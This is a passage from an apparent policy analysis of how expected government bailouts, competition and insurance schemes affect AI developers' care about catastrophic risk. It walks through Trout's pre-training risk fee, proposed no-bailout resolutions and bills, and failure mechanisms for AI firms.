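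Fear of extinction restrains only people who think it is likely. Trout warns that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. If the owners in the example believed the chance of an accident was 0.1% instead of 1%, they would value the care at only 0.05 even without a backstop. Excessive optimism can therefore reduce care more than a guaranteed rescue would.

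### Competition between developers

Competition may be a stronger reason to neglect safety than the expectation of a backstop. Trout finds that customers give AI companies strong reason to fix frequent, visible faults, such as chatbots that invent facts. Preventing a rare catastrophe that would harm outsiders wins few customers, and the time it takes may let a rival get ahead. Many industry leaders also believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as a human will shape the future of the world, which gives them a reason besides money to race.

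Bessent argued that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Each of them can, but one that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to the others. Suppose that the extra care delays the developer's next model and so raises by 0.2 percentage points the chance that rivals drive it out of business. Owners with 100 at stake then lose 0.2 on average, on top of the cost of the care. The table shows the most they would pay for the care under this assumption. In every case a rescue leaves them with half of their assets.

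| What the owners expect | Most they would pay for care ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| No rescue of any kind | 0.30 |
| Rescue only if rivals ruin them | 0.40 |
| Rescue only after an accident | 0.05 |
| Rescue in both cases | 0.15 |

A financial backstop makes the developer more careful here because the developer loses less if it falls behind. Evans and Gilpatric's model suggests this effect, and a promise of help in recessions affects a bank in a similar way. However, the table holds the developer's speed constant, and a company with cheaper loans might well build faster.

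An accident backstop still reduces what the owners would pay for care by 0.25, as it did without competition. But competition has already lowered that amount, so the same reduction removes most of what is left. Competition makes an accident backstop harmless only when it is strong enough by itself to stop owners from paying for care. If the delay raised the chance of ruin by half a percentage point, owners who expected no rescue would already pay nothing for the care, so a backstop after accidents could not reduce the amount further.

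Trout thinks money matters little to some of these decisions, and suspects that Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies, OpenAI and xAI, had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition about two unusual people, but it is plausible of anyone who thinks the future of humanity depends on who wins the AI race. A change in the chance of a bailout would hardly affect such a person's decisions.

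### Evidence on AI developers

None of the sources above contains direct evidence that an AI developer has taken less care because it expected public help. Friar's remark comes closest to an admission, but it concerned the cost of borrowing. Trout treats charity hazard as a growing possibility and calls for more research into how often governments provide such help when someone is clearly to blame.

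Some evidence suggests that developers neglect rare catastrophes, but competition, optimism, an inability to pay full damages or an expected rescue could each explain this neglect. Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or finished them after releasing a model, and notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority.

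The evidence from other industries is better for the effect of judgment-proofness than for that of expected rescues. According to Trout, studies of pollution and other environmental damage find strong signs that firms take less care when they could not pay for the harm. The best evidence on the effect of expected rescues comes from banks, such as the German ones that got into trouble more often where help was more likely. Bank supervisors can measure bad loans every year, but an AI developer could take too many risks for a decade without an accident, and its records would look the same as a careful developer's.

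Researchers could test whether lenders expect a financial backstop for AI developers, much as they have done with banks. OpenAI's partners have borrowed heavily, so the interest rates on their debt might show whether lenders thought a rescue more likely after Friar's remark and less likely after Sacks's reply. That would measure what lenders expect if a developer runs out of money. To learn whether the prospect of public help after an accident affects safety, researchers would need an event that changed that prospect for some developers but not others, and a record of how long each developer tested its models before and after the event.

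## Which commitment devices could work for AI developers

Without waiting for such evidence, politicians and campaigners have begun proposing ways to prevent an AI bailout. As with banks, a proposal can change the consequences of a rescue for the people who approve it, the harm a failure does to society, what the owners keep, or which risks a developer may take. The most prominent proposals so far are meant to make a rescue harder to approve.

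### Declarations against a bailout

On 29 October 2026, Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, two Democratic members of Congress, introduced a resolution with eleven co-sponsors that would state the U.S. House of Representatives' opposition to "any measure to rescue insolvent artificial intelligence-related firms". It lists methods that officials used in 2008, such as the Federal Reserve's emergency loans and the Treasury's currency stabilisation fund, and also opposes using them for financial firms that fail because of AI investments. Insolvent AI firms would go through ordinary bankruptcy. Executives who had taken excessive risks would return their gains and anything they had bought with them, including survival bunkers.

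Luckey's *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (2026) states that the resolution is nonbinding and does not change existing law. Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress. Manríquez's *'Let Them Fail'* (2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that Waters is in line to chair the House Financial Services Committee. It adds that the sponsors will have to reintroduce the resolution because the present Congress ends in January. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce his own resolution, the first by a senator.

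A nonbinding statement can make a rescue more politically damaging, because opponents will quote it against anyone who changes sides. Some evidence suggests that voters punish politicians who support bailouts. The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026), an opinion article by two members of the Revolving Door Project, cites a poll in which opponents of the 2008 bank bailouts outnumbered supporters by 33 percentage points, and a 2010 analysis which concluded that Democrats who had voted against the bailout benefited from doing so. But Congress approved the money anyway, before its members faced the voters. In the rescue game, a rescue saves society 20, so a pledge would deter an official only if breaking it did them harm equivalent to more than 20.

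Congress also makes this pledge, while the Federal Reserve and the Treasury are the most likely to break it. Manríquez points out that an emergency loan needs approval only from the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury Secretary, and that the Secretary can use the stabilisation fund with the president's approval. Neither requires a vote in Congress. A law restricting both powers would constrain them more than a resolution. Congress could suspend the law in a crisis, as it did with a similar restriction in March 2020, but members would have to vote for the suspension in public.

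The word "insolvent" leaves another loophole. A developer in trouble will say that it is only short of cash and that its profits are on the way. Officials could accept this, lend it money and say they had respected the resolution. They can't reliably tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash, and a developer is harder to value because most of its worth lies in profits it has not yet earned.

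The sponsors' plans to help everyone else may matter more than their refusal to help the firms. The Congressional Progressive Caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists public spending on jobs, unemployment insurance, housing assistance and protection for pension savers. This help would reduce the harm from a collapse, which would make it easier to refuse a bailout. Protection for pension savers needs careful design because pension funds supply money to the private lenders that finance data centres. A government that covered the funds' losses would be protecting the developers' creditors.

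Campaigners such as the Revolving Door Project want the government to rule out bailouts entirely, and AI Now Institute's *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail* urges members of Congress to say clearly that there will be none. Dovis and Kirpalani's work on reputation suggests that, after the rescues of 2008 and 2023, officials would do better to make a narrower promise they can keep, such as letting owners and long-term lenders take losses while the services continue.

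### A way for an AI company to fail

That narrower promise needs a procedure. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a May 2026 report by Matthew Scherer, argues that bankruptcy courts already provide one. Bankruptcy is too slow for banks, but AI companies do not hold people's deposits. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company keeps operating under court protection from its creditors while it renegotiates its debts. Few jobs are at stake either. OpenAI had roughly 4,000 employees when Scherer wrote, compared with 242,000 at General Motors in 2008.

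Scherer recommends "speed bankruptcy" for financial firms that fail because they lent to the AI industry. Ownership would pass at once from shareholders to creditors. He would also regulate cloud computing, the rented computing power on which much of the internet runs, as a public utility, so its users would depend less on the fortunes of AI.

By contrast, *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the think tank New Consensus, opposes putting failed AI developers through ordinary bankruptcy. A court might sell users' private data, or sell a developer's *model weights*, the numbers that determine how its AI behaves, to a hostile government or a dominant rival. If the company shut down, hospitals and power grids that relied on its models would lose them overnight. New Consensus therefore wants a council of regulators to designate AI companies as systemically important, based on their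 size, their links to other firms and how easily customers could replace them. If one became insolvent, a public receiver would take over, dismiss the managers, wipe out the shareholders and keep the services running. A levy on the industry would pay for this, and the company would become a public research utility.

The two proposals differ partly because they assume different kinds of bankruptcy. Scherer describes a reorganisation, while many of New Consensus's fears concern a liquidation, in which the company stops operating and its assets go to the highest bidder. The US government can already block foreign purchases that threaten national security. But a reorganisation works only if somebody pays the running costs in the meantime. When General Motors went through Chapter 11 in 2009, the Treasury lent it about $30 billion because private lenders would not. A developer that had never made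 a profit would find private funding at least as hard to get, so "ordinary bankruptcy" could itself involve a bailout.

A receiver with its own fund avoids that difficulty. Like bank resolution, it would make letting a company fail less damaging, and it would leave the owners with nothing, whether the company had an accident or failed financially. Turning the company permanently into a public utility would not strengthen this commitment, and it would give the government, as owner, reasons to protect the company from rivals and regulators.

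Scherer's argument also depends on his claim, made in May, that the AI industry is not vital to the economy or to national security. As more hospitals and government agencies come to rely on AI models, that claim becomes harder to defend and the case for preparing a receiver grows stronger.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies give American sovereign funds 5% of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, its 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion. Altman had also supported a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI for every citizen. Hightower (2026), in *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout*, regards the fund as a step towards a bailout.

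One could see such a stake as payment for the public backstop. In the rescue game, owners who are certain of a rescue value the safe plan at 9.9 and the risky plan at 10.4, so a 5% stake would bring the government about 0.50 under the safe plan and 0.52 under the risky one. A rescue costs society 0.5 on average under the safe plan and 2.0 under the risky one. The stake would therefore cover almost exactly the cost of protecting a careful firm, but only about a quarter of the cost of protecting a reckless one. To cover the full cost for a reckless firm, the government would need about 19% of the shares.

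Even a 19% stake would not make the owners more careful. It reduces what they get from success and from a rescue by the same fraction under both plans, so they still prefer the risky plan when a rescue is more than 58% likely. If the government instead received a stake only when it rescued the firm, and the law set that stake at half of the owners' remaining shares, *R* would fall from 8 to 4 and the owners would choose the safe plan.

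A stake would also give the government a small additional reason to rescue the developer, since it would share in whatever value the rescue preserved. In the example, that share is 5% of 8, or 0.4, which is small compared with the 20 that a rescue already saves. It could still decide a close case, and officials may give it too much weight because a loss on public shares appears in the accounts. The Open Markets Institute also warns that companies will present a bailout as an investment. A government that already owns shares could buy more without having to call it a rescue.

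The greater danger is that owning shares would give the government a reason to avoid safety rules. A government with 5% of every leading developer earns more when they all grow quickly, and a rule that delays their products reduces the value of its shares. Equal stakes would at least give it less reason to favour one developer over another, while a stake in OpenAI alone would give it more reason to favour OpenAI.

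### Charging for the risk before training

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, starts from the view that governments cannot credibly refuse to rescue a vital industry or help disaster victims, and so already insure AI developers without charging them. Trout would make this insurance explicit and compulsory. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and the government would cover the harm if the resulting model caused a disaster.

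The fee should equal the expected harm. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and extra care halves that chance. The fee should therefore be $5 billion without the care (0.01 × $500 billion) and $2.5 billion with it (0.005 × $500 billion). Taking care saves the developer $2.5 billion, which is what the care is worth to society. Without the scheme, owners with $100 billion at stake would value the care at only $0.5 billion. Trout's fee closes this gap because the developer pays before any accident, when it still has money.

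Someone has to estimate the 1%. A government agency would judge how bad each kind of disaster would be, but Trout would get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers' own. The developers' experts know things the agency does not, and a survey lets them report what that knowledge implies without revealing trade secrets.

#### Paying experts to be honest

Nobody can check an expert's forecast of a disaster that may never happen, so Trout uses a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's information score is

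log(share who gave it / share whom respondents expected to give it).

Suppose the survey asks whether a certain model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster. Respondents expect 25% to say yes, but 40% do. "Yes" then scores log(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47, and "no" scores log(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will expect more people to say yes than the other respondents predict, and will therefore expect the honest answer to score well. Honesty is the best strategy only for respondents who believe that most of the others are honest too.

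A developer has an obvious reason to lie, since a lower risk estimate reduces its fee. Trout suggests making the rewards very large, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. However, a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees has a reason to exaggerate their risks. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' costs. Trout's other safeguards seem more reliable. Independent experts would make up most of the respondents, the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers, and nobody could run a private survey shortly beforehand.

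Trout would spend the fees on safety research that the developers choose. Under a formula called *quadratic financing*, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give 1 each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = 16, of which 12 is public money. If one developer gives 4, the project gets 2² = 4 and no public money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which no developer would fund adequately alone.

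#### When the price is wrong

The scheme removes any fear of liability the developer had, so it relies entirely on the fee to encourage care. Trout recommends basing the fee on *effective compute*, the amount of calculation in a training run adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended only on effective compute, a developer would pay the same whether or not it spent months on testing, so it would gain nothing from the extra care. Trout also mentions individual fees, which seem essential.

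The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards honesty, but all the experts can be honestly wrong about something that has never happened. If they put the chance of a disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, the care would reduce the fee by only 0.25, less than the 0.5 the care was worth without any scheme. In this example, the scheme is better than none only if the experts' estimate is at least a fifth of the true risk. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and the funding formula need more testing.

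Trout notes that even governments could not pay the damages from an existential disaster. The fee could still discourage developers from risking one, because they pay it in advance, whether or not anyone could pay compensation later. But a sensible fee is hard to set. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, a one in ten thousand chance of extinction would call for a fee of $800 billion. No developer could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban.

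Trout prefers the scheme to a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who would have courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that suggest a danger of much larger ones. Such accidents may be hard to identify, and Trout suspects that companies would consider spending on good lawyers a safer investment than spending on safety research. Weil's approach has the advantage of responding to an accident that has happened.

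### The nuclear precedent and private insurance

American nuclear power has had a scheme of this kind since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It now has three layers. The operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year, which brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress has promised to consider what else the victims need. The accident at Three Mile Island cost insurers about $71 million, so the operators have never had to contribute to the shared layer.

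In the scheme's early decades, the government paid for harm beyond what private insurance covered and charged each plant a fee for this. Trout criticises the fee because it depended only on the plant's maximum power, so it gave operators a reason to build smaller plants but not to run them more carefully.

The shared layer is more promising because each operator may have to pay for the others' accidents. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own institute to inspect plants. Suppose that five AI developers each agreed to pay up to 20 after an accident at any of them, and that the law capped their liability there. If one developer halved a 1% risk, this would be worth 0.1 to that developer and 0.4 to its four rivals. The rivals would have good reason to demand such care, but they could do so only if the developer let their inspectors examine its most valuable secrets. Without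 that access, the cap would have reduced the developer's own incentive to take care from 0.5 to 0.1.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends compulsory insurance for leading AI developers. If a developer had to insure against the first $20 billion of harm and the insurer priced the risk correctly, halving the risk would save the developer $0.1 billion in premiums. Its owners would still lose their own $100 billion in the $500 billion accident, so halving the risk would be worth $0.6 billion to them in total. That is a small improvement, although an insurer might reduce the risk more by insisting on inspections than by charging the premium.

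| Arrangement | What the care is worth to the owners ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| Full public cover, fee based only on computing power | 0 |
| Liability capped at 20, with rivals paying the same | 0.1 |
| No cover, certain rescue that leaves owners half | 0.25 |
| No cover and no rescue | 0.5 |
| Compulsory private insurance of 20 | 0.6 |
| Full public cover, fee based on the developer's own risk | 2.5 |

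*Catastrophe bonds* could bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors place money in a trust and earn extra interest, but lose the money if a specified disaster happens. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims do not depend on anyone's promise to pay. The extra interest would also give a public estimate of the risk, which a regulator could compare with the experts' survey. If investors saw a 1% chance of a disaster each year, they would want at least one percentage point more than the safe rate.

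The contract would have to define an AI disaster precisely enough for a court to tell whether AI caused, say, a long power cut. The market for catastrophe bonds is worth only tens of billions of dollars, far less than the harm in the example. Bond prices also could not reflect the danger of extinction, because investors who expected no one to survive would not care about losing their money.

Private insurance reduces the government's temptation to step in, because victims who have been paid by insurers need less from the government. But neither insurance nor bonds would stop the government from rescuing the developer.

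### Letting the weakest developer fail

If other companies can take a failed developer's place, as Sacks argued, the authority has little reason to rescue it. But customers must be able to switch. A small business might replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon, but a hospital that has spent a year testing a model for medical use cannot switch so quickly. Regulators could require critical users to keep a tested alternative, much as Philippon and Wang recommend more than one provider for essential financial services. Rivals would also need spare computing power. They could rent the failed developer's data centres, which would survive the bankruptcy, but only if its creditors agreed quickly.

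Developers may also fail together. The American Prospect describes the major AI companies as lending to one another, so that one failure could leave the whole industry short of cash. New Consensus cites the plan by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI filled its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Technical faults can also spread widely. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled some 8.5 million computers. If every leading model had the same flaw, customers could not avoid it by switching from one to another.

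If AI developers failed together, the authority could still help only those that had done better than the others, as Philippon and Wang propose for banks. But it would be hard to choose a measure for ranking them. A developer that skipped safety tests may have launched its products sooner and lost less money, so a ranking by financial results could reward the carelessness the authority wants to prevent. A ranking by accidents would provide little information, because serious accidents are rare.

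The authority could instead make support conditional on verified care. Suppose it rescued only developers that had passed an independent safety audit before the accident, and let their owners keep half of their 100. Careful owners would expect to lose 0.005 × 50 = 0.25, and careless ones 0.01 × 100 = 1. Care would therefore reduce their expected loss by 0.75, compared with 0.5 when nobody expects a rescue. But the authority would have to refuse to rescue a developer that had failed the audit, which would be easy only if other developers could replace it.

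Each refusal to bail out a developer also makes the next refusal harder, because when a rival absorbs the failed company, fewer companies remain to take over the work of the next one that fails. The Open Markets Institute expects the largest cloud companies to buy weakened competitors in a crash, and calls official approval of such mergers a covert bailout. Competition authorities could direct the failed company's assets to smaller or new firms, although the largest companies would probably offer more money and act faster.

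### Safety rules set in advance

A safety rule acts directly on the developer's choice, so it can work even if nobody believes a promise about bailouts. It also applies to developers that couldn't pay the damages they owed and to those whose founders care little about money.

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Courts usually enforce a duty of care after someone has been harmed, so it deters a developer only as far as the developer can pay. The government could block a model before any harm occurs.

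Casar, who wrote the House resolution, also supports a much stricter bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. It would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need approval before releasing such systems. It would also permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty that can deter people whose company has nothing left to lose. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

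Enforcing such a rule can be as time-inconsistent as refusing a bailout. Suppose that a model costs 10 to train and will earn 12 if the developer releases it, with a 1% chance of causing 500 of harm. The expected harm is 5, so society would be better off without the project (12 − 10 − 5 = −3). But once the developer has trained the model, the 10 is already spent, like the cost of the houses on the flood plain. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release then compares earnings of 12 with expected harm of 5, and approves it. The owners would lose 100 in an accident, an expected loss of 1, so they expect to gain 12 − 10 − 1 = 1 and train the model.

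A rule that applies before training avoids this, because the developer has not yet spent the money. Trout's fee is due before training, and the pause in the Sanders bill would take effect before development. Release rules are still necessary, since nobody can know everything about a model before it exists, but a regulator that relies on them alone will keep having to rule on models that developers have already spent heavily to build.

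A financial crisis would add to the pressure. If a weakened developer said that six more months of testing would bankrupt it, a regulator could save it by waiving the tests. That would be a bailout without government spending, and the public would bear the extra risk of an accident. The Casar and Waters resolution covers this case in its title, which rejects "exceptional regulatory support" as well as money. In banking, the Open Markets Institute argues that industry influence has badly weakened enforcement of the Dodd-Frank Act, and that both Trump administrations cut the law back.

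Companies can also seek to limit a regulator's powers while legislators are still writing the law. Law Commentary, which published Luckey's article, also reported that the AI developer Anthropic had privately proposed to lawmakers a safety bill that would restrict when the government can block dangerous models. Such a restriction might prevent arbitrary decisions, but it would make it easier for a reluctant regulator to do nothing.

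Requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model can make leniency harder than giving a regulator the power to block it, because an official then has to sign for a dangerous model before it reaches the market and can expect questions after an accident. A second enforcer also helps, because a developer that wins over one government still has to deal with the other. California, for example, sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in while federal officials were still promoting the industry. The Senate draft would override state AI laws and could leave enforcement to the federal government, which has the most reason to want American developers to stay ahead of China.
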